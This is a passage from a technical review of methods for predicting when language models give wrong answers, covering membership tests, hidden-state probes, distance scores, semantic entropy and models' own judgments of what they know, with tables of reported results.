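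One reason for these poor results is that a model usually sees a text only a few times among a vast number of others, which leaves a weak trace (*Gap-K%*, 2026). Another is that the line between seen and unseen text is blurry, since an unseen text may overlap heavily with the training data, while a light paraphrase of a training text no longer matches it exactly (*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, 2026). Min-K% also tends to mistake unseen text made of common words for training data (*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models*, 2024). This error resembles the high likelihood of house numbers.

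### Training exposure and correct answers

Even a perfect membership test might predict accuracy poorly, because a model can learn a fact from many documents without having seen the question. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) directly tested the connection between training data and accuracy. The researchers used the RedPajama models, whose training data are public, and built an index of 1.3 trillion tokens. They then counted how often sequences of one to five tokens from each question, and from parts of the model's answer, occurred in the data.

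The counts for the question predicted correct answers with an AUROC of about 0.6 on two sets of open questions, TriviaQA and NQ-Open. On CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage, the counts had no measurable relationship with accuracy. The average log-probability of the answer was a better predictor on all three sets. Accuracy rose with the answer's own frequency up to a point, but the most frequent answers were often wrong, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to memorized or formulaic phrases.

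They then trained classifiers on the answer's log-probability, with and without the other features, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On TriviaQA, the extra features raised the accuracy of a small decision tree from 77.3% to 78.1%, which is within the variation between runs. On NQ-Open, accuracy rose from 59% to 73%, but a threshold on log-probability reached 64% there, with a standard deviation of 13 points between runs. The added features also included the likelihood of the question, so the gains may not come entirely from the counts.

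### Probes for seen queries and for wrong answers

In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one type of probe to detect whether Llama 2 7B had seen a query's subject in training and another to predict whether the model's answer would be wrong. Both used the hidden state at the last token of the query, before the model answered.

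For the first probe, they asked the model for details about BBC news stories from 2020, which the training data probably covered, and from 2024, after the model's release. They matched the two groups for length and general meaning. The probe was about 80% accurate. This result is open to the same doubt as the tests on Wikipedia pages, because the groups still differed in date and the probe may have detected names and topics typical of 2024.

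The second type of probe covered 15 kinds of task, including question answering, summarization and translation, and averaged 84% accuracy. Its accuracy ranged from 77% for translation to 96% for converting numbers. The query's perplexity was a much less consistent predictor, with 50% accuracy for translation and 92% for turning data into text.

The 84% doesn't show that errors are easier to detect than unseen queries, because the probes used different queries and the error labels left out difficult cases. Ji and colleagues labelled an answer only if three automatic measures agreed that it was good or bad, which removed many partly correct answers. The data also came from more than 700 datasets, so a probe could do well by recognizing datasets the model usually handles badly. The question-answering probe's accuracy fell from 83% to 73% on kinds of questions absent from its training. A probe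 trained on translation was only 38% accurate on questions, worse than guessing.

Another of their results suggests that much of the signal comes from the query. They predicted Llama's errors from the hidden states of a different model, Mistral 7B, given the same query. These predictions were 81.0% accurate on questions, compared with 82.6% using Llama's own states, and the gap was at most four points on the other three tasks they compared. Seo and colleagues found a larger gap when the outside network was very small. This may be because Mistral, unlike a very small network, has learned many of the same facts as Llama and does poorly on the same questions.

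The probe also made the kind of error one would expect from a signal about the topic. It predicted that Llama would answer correctly when asked for the tough, flexible connective tissue that contains collagen, but Llama answered "ligaments" instead of "cartilage".

### Distance scores for summaries and translations

Distance scores are easier to interpret when a model has been fine-tuned on one known dataset. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, studied a model fine-tuned to summarize BBC articles. They averaged the hidden states of each text into one vector *z* and measured its Mahalanobis distance from the fine-tuning data. Because some texts are unusual by any standard, they subtracted the distance from a large sample of general web text:

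$$d_{\mathrm{rel}}(z) = d_{\mathrm{Maha}}(z;\ \text{fine-tuning data}) - d_{\mathrm{Maha}}(z;\ \text{web text})$$

Measured on the summaries, this relative distance separated out-of-distribution CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles with an AUROC of 0.96. Perplexity scored 0.42, because summaries of the CNN and Daily Mail articles were more predictable to the model than summaries of BBC articles. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted".

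Ren and colleagues then had people rate 100 summaries from each of four datasets. The table gives the average rating, rescaled so that the maximum is 1, and how well each score predicted the ratings, measured by Kendall's τ. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently.

| | BBC | CNN and Daily Mail | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues | All four |
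|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.38 | – |
| τ, perplexity | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| τ, distance of the source text | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| τ, distance of the summary | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

The distance of the source text predicted almost nothing within any dataset, yet it reached 0.34 when Ren and colleagues pooled them, because the distance differed between datasets and the model summarized some datasets better than others. The invented example of 200 subjects shows the same pattern. The distance of the summary was more informative, but mainly when the source was unlike the training data. Combining perplexity with both distances gave 0.42 on the pooled data but only 0.24 on BBC articles, where perplexity alone did slightly better.

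Ren and colleagues also tested a translation model, which did best on legal texts even though they had classed those texts as out-of-domain. Based on the distance score, the legal texts were more familiar to the model than its in-domain data, probably because the two shared so much vocabulary. The score was therefore a better guide to quality than the dataset's label.

### Distance from correct answers

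General-purpose models have no in-domain dataset of this kind. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, found that distances based on one average vector per answer were usually no better than abstaining at random. They instead measured a distance for each generated token and averaged the results. They also measured these distances from tokens in the model's own good answers rather than from its training data.

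The second change was essential. It improved results by 0.2 to 0.3 on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and on a set of medical questions. On the scale used, 0 is random abstention and 1 is an ideal ranking. The change also altered the score's meaning, because a high distance now indicates that an answer is unlike the model's previous correct answers, whatever the training data contained.

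The full method fits a regression that predicts answer quality from the distances at every layer. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on the same scale. The last column is for a version trained only on other datasets.

| Test | Answer probability | Distance alone | Both | Both, trained on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.70 | – |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
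| SciQ (science) | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.64 | – |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The distances helped most with arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. On TriviaQA, the closest of these tests to plain factual recall, combining them with the answer's probability barely improved on using the probability alone. The fall from 0.35 to 0.12 on TruthfulQA shows that what counts as a normal correct answer can depend on the dataset. A second way of combining the two scores did better when trained on other datasets, reaching 0.28 on TruthfulQA and 0.77 on MMLU.

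Vazhentsev and colleagues also scored individual claims in long answers by Mistral 7B. The distance method had an AUROC of 0.65 for finding false claims, compared with 0.62 for a claim's probability. A more refined probability score reached 0.72, and adding the distances raised this to 0.75.

### Two geometric scores

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza et al., 2026) applies two novelty scores from image classification to each token that a language model generates. Neither score needs labelled answers or repeated sampling, and each added about 2% to the running time.

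Let *z* be the final hidden state before the model chooses a token, *w<sub>c</sub>* the weight vector for token *c*, and *ĉ* the token with the highest logit. The first score, *NCI*, measures how closely the hidden state points towards the weight vector of that token:

$$s_{\mathrm{NCI}}(z) = \frac{(z-\mu)\cdot w_{\hat c}}{\lVert z-\mu\rVert_2}$$

where μ is the average hidden state in the training data. The second, *fDBD*, measures how far the hidden state would have to move before another token *c* overtook the first:

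$$D(z,c) = \frac{\left|(w_{\hat c}-w_c)\cdot z + (b_{\hat c}-b_c)\right|}{\lVert w_{\hat c}-w_c\rVert_2}$$

The numerator is the gap between the two logits, and *b* is a constant added to each logit. If the gap is 2 and the weight vectors are 0.5 apart, the distance is 4. The fDBD score averages this distance over the *k* strongest alternatives and divides the average by the length of *z* − μ. Liu and colleagues average both scores over all tokens in an answer, and a low average suggests a hallucination.

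They couldn't compute μ, because that would require the training data. As a stand-in, they used the point at which the logits of all the tokens are as nearly equal as possible. If *W* contains all the weight vectors and *P* is a matrix that subtracts the average logit, this point is

$$z_{*} = -(W^{\top}PW)^{\dagger}\,W^{\top}P\,b$$

where † marks a generalized inverse. The reasoning is that in a well-trained classifier the average hidden state should lie near the point of greatest uncertainty. Llama 3.2 3B has no constants *b*, so the formula gives zero, and μ drops out of both scores.

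The main test was CSQA, a set of 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, such as where a revolving door also serves as a security measure (a bank). The model writes out its reasoning before it chooses. For Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.632, NCI 0.661 and fDBD 0.692 with its best setting of *k*. Using a real average of hidden states from the CSQA training questions lowered NCI's AUROC to 0.628, below that of perplexity. That average came from a single set of questions and may represent the model's full training data poorly, but the result gives no evidence that information about where familiar states lie improves the score.

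The table gives results on other tests, with fDBD averaged over the whole vocabulary.

| Model | Test | Perplexity | NCI | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | GSM8K | 0.696 | 0.763 | 0.756 |
| | AQuA (algebra) | 0.729 | 0.744 | 0.758 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.682 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CSQA | 0.619 | 0.716 | 0.715 |
| | GSM8K | 0.715 | 0.758 | 0.772 |
| | AQuA | 0.717 | 0.782 | 0.771 |
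| Qwen3 32B | CSQA | 0.584 | 0.645 | 0.657 |
| | GSM8K | 0.769 | 0.758 | 0.806 |
| | AQuA | 0.539 | 0.603 | 0.654 |

The improvement over perplexity is fairly consistent, though some of the figures are uncertain because AQuA has only 254 questions. Perplexity is not always the strongest baseline. For Llama on CSQA, maximum softmax probability scored 0.660, about the same as NCI, but for Qwen2.5 it was no better than chance on any of the three tests. Semantic entropy scored 0.606 for Llama on CSQA, but it used only three samples per question, and different chains of reasoning are hard to compare.

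### Novelty or a close alternative

Liu and colleagues present their work as a form of out-of-distribution detection, but several details suggest that the scores measure how close the model came to choosing a different token. The strongest evidence is that including more alternative tokens barely changed the results. For Llama on CSQA, fDBD scored 0.686 with only the runner-up token, 0.692 with the best 1,000 alternatives, and 0.682 with the whole vocabulary, so nearly all the useful information came from comparing the top two tokens.

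The formulas support the same conclusion. When μ and *b* are zero, doubling every number in the hidden state doubles the logits but leaves both scores unchanged. The scores therefore don't measure the overall strength of the evidence, which the energy score uses to recognize familiar images.

A model may give several tokens similar probabilities even when the text is familiar. After "She ordered a cup of", for example, "coffee" and "tea" may score about equally because both are so common in the training data. A model may also complete a sentence about an invented person with high probability if the wording allows only one kind of ending. The analogy with image classification is imperfect too, because a language model can spell out any true answer with its existing tokens and so has no unknown classes.

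Liu and colleagues tested their scores against right and wrong answers, not against seen and unseen text, so the scores may also carry some information about novelty. How close the model is to choosing another token may predict errors better than novelty does, as label uncertainty did for image classifiers. But this measure will miss errors that come from a firmly learned false link, because the model is then far from choosing any other token.

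The tests are also better evidence about reasoning than about recall. The scores can detect uncertainty at many points in a long chain of reasoning, but a trivia answer often has only a few tokens. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method's advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, and Vazhentsev and colleagues' distances added almost nothing on the same test.

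## Signals tied to the particular question or answer

Models often recall some facts about a subject but not others, and the subject's familiarity can't show which ones a model will recall. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, collected about four facts each for 3,669 football players, films, cities and songs. By their criteria, Gemma 2 2B could recall some but not all of the facts for 1,865 of these entities, or 51%. Signals that depend on the whole question or on the answer could in principle separate the facts a model recalls from the rest.

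### Directions for recalled and forgotten facts

Tamoyan and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "The director of the movie Inception is" and trained a probe on the hidden state at the last token. That state can reflect both the name and the relation, unlike the state at the end of the name, where Ferrando and colleagues measured their latents. The probe finds one direction in the hidden states, and a state's position along it indicates whether the model will recall the fact or has "forgotten" it.

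Tamoyan and colleagues labeled each fact by how highly the model ranked the tokens of the correct answer among all possible tokens, not by the answers the model gave. A token in the top 500 counted as known and one in the bottom 30% as forgotten, and the more common kind decided the fact's label. This avoids the problem of matching differently worded answers, but it is lenient. A fact can count as known even if Gemma 2 ranks hundreds of wrong tokens, out of a vocabulary of about 256,000, above each correct one. The probe therefore predicts whether the model ranks the correct answer fairly high, which is easier than predicting whether the model will give that answer.

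The table shows results on facts the probes had not been trained on. The baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the more common label. Pythia is a family of open models that differ mainly in size.

| Model | AUROC | Accuracy | Baseline accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.90 | 82% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 83% | 56% |
| Pythia 70M | 0.55 | 82% | 82% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.84 | 83% | 80% |
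| Pythia 6.9B | 0.86 | 83% | 75% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.85 | 79% | 67% |

The smallest Pythia model has almost no usable signal. The paper reports that above that size, the probe's lead over the baseline grows with model size, but the AUROC hardly changes between 1.4 and 12 billion parameters. The lead grows mainly because larger models know more of the facts, which makes the labels more balanced and lowers the baseline.

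In Gemma 2 2B, the probe's accuracy rises over about the first five layers, then stays near 82% until it declines slightly in the last layers. In Pythia 1.4B, the probe does no better than the baseline before the model is trained, improves quickly early in training, and then levels off.

On altered prompts, Gemma's probe was about 80% accurate with quotation marks around the name and 79% accurate after an unrelated sentence about a cat. Its accuracy fell to 76% when the prompt first asked for the fact as a question, and to 65% when three other facts about the same entity came first. The last result matters most in practice, because a conversation about a subject usually contains other facts about it. But the added facts may also have changed what the model could recall, which would make the labels from the original prompts inaccurate.

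The AUROC of 0.90 pools all subjects and relations, so the probe could reach it without any information about individual facts. If a model could name the country of 95 out of 100 cities but the mayor of only 10, a probe that detected only which relation the prompt asked about would have an AUROC of 0.93. That probe would also usually rank two facts about the same city correctly without any information about the city, so comparing facts about one subject is not enough to show that a signal is specific to a fact.

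### Probes on the question

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained a similar probe with the model's actual answers as labels. They took the hidden state *h* at the question's last token, before the model had written anything, and averaged it separately over questions the model went on to answer rightly and wrongly. The difference between the averages gives a direction, and the score is a state's position along it:

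$$w = \mu_{\mathrm{right}} - \mu_{\mathrm{wrong}}, \qquad s(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. They trained the probe on TriviaQA and tested it on other kinds of question. For comparison, they trained a classifier that saw only the question's text, as represented by a separate OpenAI model. The table gives AUROCs for two of the six models they tested.

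| Test questions | Llama 3.1 8B, text | Llama 3.1 8B, probe | Llama 3.3 70B, text | Llama 3.3 70B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| A person's year of birth | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| A city's country | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

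The text classifier beat the probe on TriviaQA itself for five of the six models, but the probe did better on birth years and countries for all six, by 0.06 to 0.22. The hidden states therefore seem to contain information about the model's own abilities that carries over to new topics better than cues in the wording do, although none of it carried over to GSM8K.

That information could still be the subject's familiarity. The questions in the birth-year test differ mainly in the person they ask about, and the researchers did not compare the probe with page views. For Mistral 7B, the highest-scoring correct answers were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction measures something like confidence, partly because questions that the model answered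 with "I don't know" had the lowest scores. In Cheang and colleagues' experiment, a probe at this position also performed poorly on errors based on a false link.

### Probes on the answer

A hidden state at the end of the question can't reflect an error the model makes later, while writing its response. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, therefore probed the tokens that contain the answer, such as those of "Hartford" in the response "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". They used a second language model to find the answer tokens in each response.

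| Signal (AUROC) | Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | Mistral 7B, math | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit within the answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Probe, end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe, end of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe, answer tokens | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The probe's performance was high just after the question, declined as the response went on, and peaked at the answer. Earlier studies probed only the last token of a response, so they underestimated how much information the hidden states contain.

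The probes did not transfer well. Orgad and colleagues trained one on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, but few were much higher than the AUROC of the lowest logit, which needs no training. Even this comparison favors the probes, because the researchers counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, reasoning that a reversed signal is still informative. Transfer was better between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that directions learned from their narrower datasets were mostly at right angles to one another. Both results are evidence against a single internal signal of truth that a probe could learn from one dataset and use on all others.

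Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. Probes identified questions that drew more than ten different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but managed only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions to which the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

### Semantic entropy

Variation between sampled answers can also serve as a signal directly, without a probe. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, aimed to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next. Their method samples about ten answers to a question and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the simplest version of the calculation. If *K* is the number of answers and |*C<sub>k</sub>*|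 the number in group *k*, then

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{|C_k|}{K}$$

Here are three invented sets of ten answers to the question "What is the capital of Connecticut?"

| Answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 6 Hartford, 3 New Haven, 1 Bridgeport | 0.90 |
| 10 Hartford, each in different words | 0 |
| 10 New Haven | 0 |

A method that treated each wording as a separate answer would give the second set an entropy of 2.30, the highest possible for ten answers. Grouping the answers by meaning corrects this. But the third set, in which every answer is wrong, also scores 0.

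Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.69, as did a probe on the final hidden state. But the grouping can cause false alarms. For a question about the launch of a television service, it put "1 October 1998" and "1998" in separate groups, which made the model appear uncertain.

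Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy doesn't detect errors a model makes consistently. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) isolated such errors by selecting cases where 15 sampled answers all matched the model's most probable answer in meaning and were all wrong. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 for these errors and 0.88 for the others. The definition nearly guarantees the first figure, since answers that all agree have the lowest possible entropy and no correct answer can score lower. The frequency of these errors matters more, and they did not become rarer in larger models. The same paper cites a result in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, when more than 80% of its sampled answers agreed.

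Common misconceptions are another source of consistent errors. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy from five samples reached 0.58 on TruthfulQA, while probes reached 0.77 to 0.92. Semantic entropy also has a single value for each question, so it can't show which sampled answer is right.

### Invented entities in long answers

A long answer can mix true and false statements, and one score for the whole answer can't show which are false. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) use a probe to score each token as the model writes it. They had models write detailed answers about people, court cases, scientific topics and publications. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date and citation and labelled it as supported or not. Each of these entities gets the highest score among its tokens, which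 suits errors that occupy only part of a phrase, such as the last digits of a wrong year.

Of the two probes, the linear probe leaves the model unchanged, while the LoRA probe also trains small additions to the model's weights. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The probes' training data included some TriviaQA questions but no medical or math problems.

| Signal | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | TriviaQA | Math problems |
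|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes' lead was largest on long answers. On TriviaQA with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy of the token probabilities (0.94) did slightly better than the linear probe (0.92).

An invented name is unfamiliar to any model, so these probes may partly detect novelty in the answer. Consistent with this, a LoRA probe on one model usually had an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on text that another model had written, so most of the signal doesn't depend on the state of the model that made the error. But novelty can't be the whole explanation, because the probes also worked on trivia questions, where wrong answers are usually real names, and on math problems, which contain no invented entities.

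Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that false links between real entities remain a weak point. In the Karpathy error, for example, the researcher and the paper were both real, so there was no invented entity to detect.

The probes are also not reliable enough for general use. On long factual answers, the LoRA probe catches 72% of the unsupported entities at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones. Some of the remaining errors may be due to incorrect labels. In a test with deliberately altered Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure caught 81% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Using the probe to make it abstain raised that share, but reducing errors substantially also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

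### A comparison of internal signals

In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (September 2026), Liu, Tang and Tung compared many of these signals on the same answers from Qwen3.5-9B. They used four kinds: hidden states, token probabilities, the size and effect of each layer's contribution, and patterns of attention. They trained small networks on all 15 combinations of the four, using questions that require combining several facts, then selected a few networks to use together. The table gives AUROCs for answers from memory, on new questions of the same kind and on three sets of simpler questions.

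| Signal | Same kind as training | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten extra answers | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Orgad and colleagues' probe | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Hidden states only | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| The other three kinds | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Selected combination | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Hidden states were by far the best single kind of signal, but the other three together came close. Each of those three corrected between a third and a half of the mistakes made by the detector that used hidden states alone. Combining signals helped most on the simpler questions, which differed from the training data. Semantic entropy was best on TriviaQA, where the model answered 71% of the questions correctly and agreement between answers predicted accuracy well. All the scores may be somewhat high, because the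 researchers kept only answers on which three versions of a grading prompt agreed.

Liu, Tang and Tung conclude that the signal is concentrated in the answer's tokens, since removing these and retraining the detector lowered its performance more than removing the question did. For answers from memory, however, performance fell by only about 0.01 when the detector had only the question's tokens, so most of what it predicted didn't depend on the answer the model gave. Orgad and colleagues found a larger gap between question and answer tokens, perhaps because their probe used a single token of the question and this detector uses them all.

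### Difficulty and popularity

If the question alone predicts errors this well, the detectors may largely be recognizing hard questions. Seo and colleagues describe a model that is weak on history but has learned a lot about Abraham Lincoln. A probe that had learned to recognize history questions would predict errors about Lincoln too. Liu, Tang and Tung found that classifiers given only the text came within a few points of their detector on questions like those in training, but did much worse than the detector on some others.

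An entity's popularity may also affect how well models detect errors. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025) had models alter true statements to make them false, then asked the same models to find the errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 58% of the false statements when it reasoned step by step. Across 20 groups of statements, the share it caught rose with the page views of the entities involved (ρ = 0.57).

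*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tests the difficulty explanation directly, but on reasoning instead of recall. The model, which has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for each token, had to decide whether a statement in a logic puzzle was true, false or unknown. The probe used the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, in cases where the model hadn't yet stated an answer. At first, the probe seemed to work well, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.52 for the token probabilities.

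On a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, the baseline also used six facts about each question, including its length and the number of steps in the proof.

| Predictor, second set | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.53 |
| Token probabilities and question features | 0.68 |
| Hidden states | 0.68 |
| All of these | 0.73 |

Adding hidden states improved prediction by 0.15 over token probabilities alone, but by only 0.05 once the baseline also included the question's features. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain ran from −0.01 to 0.11. The second baseline was demanding because one of the six question features was which option was correct, which nobody would know for a new question.

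### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Question difficulty can't explain a signal that separates two answers to the same question. In 73 such pairs from the second set, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time (confidence interval 64% to 83%, which excludes chance), compared with 52% for the baseline.

Some of this signal may reflect how quickly the model reached an answer. In most pairs, it reached the wrong answer sooner than the right one. Of all 237 pairs, the probe was right in 76% of those where the wrong answer came sooner and in 52% of the rest. A simple classifier that read the same 48 tokens as text did as well as the probe, so the text also contained the information. The result has not yet carried over to other settings. The corresponding figures were 53% for GSM8K and 57% for another version of the model, and neither was distinguishable from chance.

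For factual recall, Orgad and colleagues used their probe to pick one of 30 sampled answers to each TriviaQA question. The probe's choices were more accurate overall than the model's usual answers. The gains reached 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions, including those the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right. Part of the gain on those questions comes from how they were grouped, since the usual answer is wrong by definition and a different choice can't lower accuracy. Still, the probe had to pick out the right answer from the wrong ones, which no familiarity score for the subject could do. The probe can't help when none of the samples is right, as when the model makes the same mistake every time.

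## A model's judgment that it can answer, before and after further training

Researchers can also ask a model whether it can answer a question. Its reply corresponds to the feeling of knowing in people, although for models the term means only the measured judgment. Unlike a familiarity score for a name, this judgment can depend on the whole question. It can become outdated when further training changes what the model knows.

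### How researchers measure the judgment

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, give the model a question, ask "Can you answer this question correctly?" and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. The score is

$$J(q) = \frac{P(\text{yes}\mid q)}{P(\text{yes}\mid q)+P(\text{no}\mid q)}$$

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, then *J* is 0.75. The model also answers the question, and the AUROC measures how well *J* separates right answers from wrong ones. A wrong answer with *J* above 0.5 is an *illusion*, and a right answer with *J* below 0.5 is an *omission*.

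Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced two similar scores in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. P(True) is the probability a model gives to a particular answer being correct. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability a model gives to knowing the answer. The model is trained to predict P(IK), using the share of its sampled answers that are correct as the target.

Simply counting how often the judgment matches the outcome can be misleading. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, found that Gemini 3 Flash answered 92.7% of trivia questions correctly and that its judgments matched the outcome 90.7% of the time. It would have done better by always answering "yes". They therefore used a measure from psychology:

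$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of "yes" judgments among questions the model gets right, and the false alarm rate is the share among those it gets wrong. Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts each rate to a position on a normal curve. The published percentages give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 53%, so its *d′* is 1.01 − 0.06, or 0.95. Gemini's rates were 97% and 88%, and its *d′* was only 0.68. Under the usual assumptions, a *d′* of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76.

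A model's stated confidence may partly reflect how famous the subject is. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models tended to rate their confidence 5 for famous entities and 3 for obscure ones. GPT-4o's ratings correlated 0.31 with fame and 0.21 with whether it had answered correctly. Claude's ratings correlated about equally with both (0.38 and 0.39). Among obscure entities, confidence had no relationship with fame but was slightly higher for facts the models knew (r = 0.13), so the ratings contained a little information about the particular fact.

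### Where the judgment appears in the network

Fu and colleagues located the judgment by *causal tracing*. They corrupted the subject of a question, restored the original hidden states one layer at a time, and checked how much the yes-or-no judgment recovered each time. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, recovery was strongest about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this was layer 20 or 21 of 28 for all six wordings they tried. Earlier causal tracing in GPT models had located factual associations about a third of the way through.

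This doesn't establish that the judgment has its own mechanism, because the late effect occurred mainly at the final tokens of the prompt, which the information for any yes-or-no answer has to reach before the model can output it. Restoration at the question's own tokens mattered most in the early and middle layers. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the location depends on the prompt, the tokens and the intervention.

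### New facts and outdated judgments

Fu and colleagues next fine-tuned seven models on factual answers and measured the judgment again. The last column shows its AUROC after they also trained the judgment.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after new facts | AUROC before | AUROC after new facts | AUROC after judgment training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
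| Qwen2.5 3B | 39% → 51% | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% → 60% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66% → 72% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% → 72% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 76% | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Accuracy rose in all seven models, while the AUROC fell in six. Most of the falls were small, and the two smallest models started near chance. Only the 3-billion-parameter model lost nearly all its signal, although in a separate experiment the 7-billion-parameter model's AUROC also fell sharply, from 0.74 to 0.59. Editing 200 facts directly into the weights also raised accuracy on those facts, from 3.5% to 64%, while the AUROC for them fell from 0.59 to 0.55.

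The AUROC can fall even if the judgment doesn't change. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, and *J* is high for 40 of those and for 10 of the questions it gets wrong, and low for the rest. The AUROC is 0.80. Training then teaches the model to answer 20 of the low-*J* questions it got wrong, without changing *J*. Accuracy rises to 70%, but 30 of the 70 correct answers now have a low *J*, and the AUROC drops to 0.62.

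An outdated confidence signal can still do well on a standard test. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, compared versions of three open models saved at different points in their initial training. Confidence scores copied from an earlier version still predicted the later version's correct answers with an AUROC above 0.8, because most easy or obscure questions stay that way. On questions that one version got right and the other got wrong, the copied scores necessarily had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because both versions had the same score for each question.

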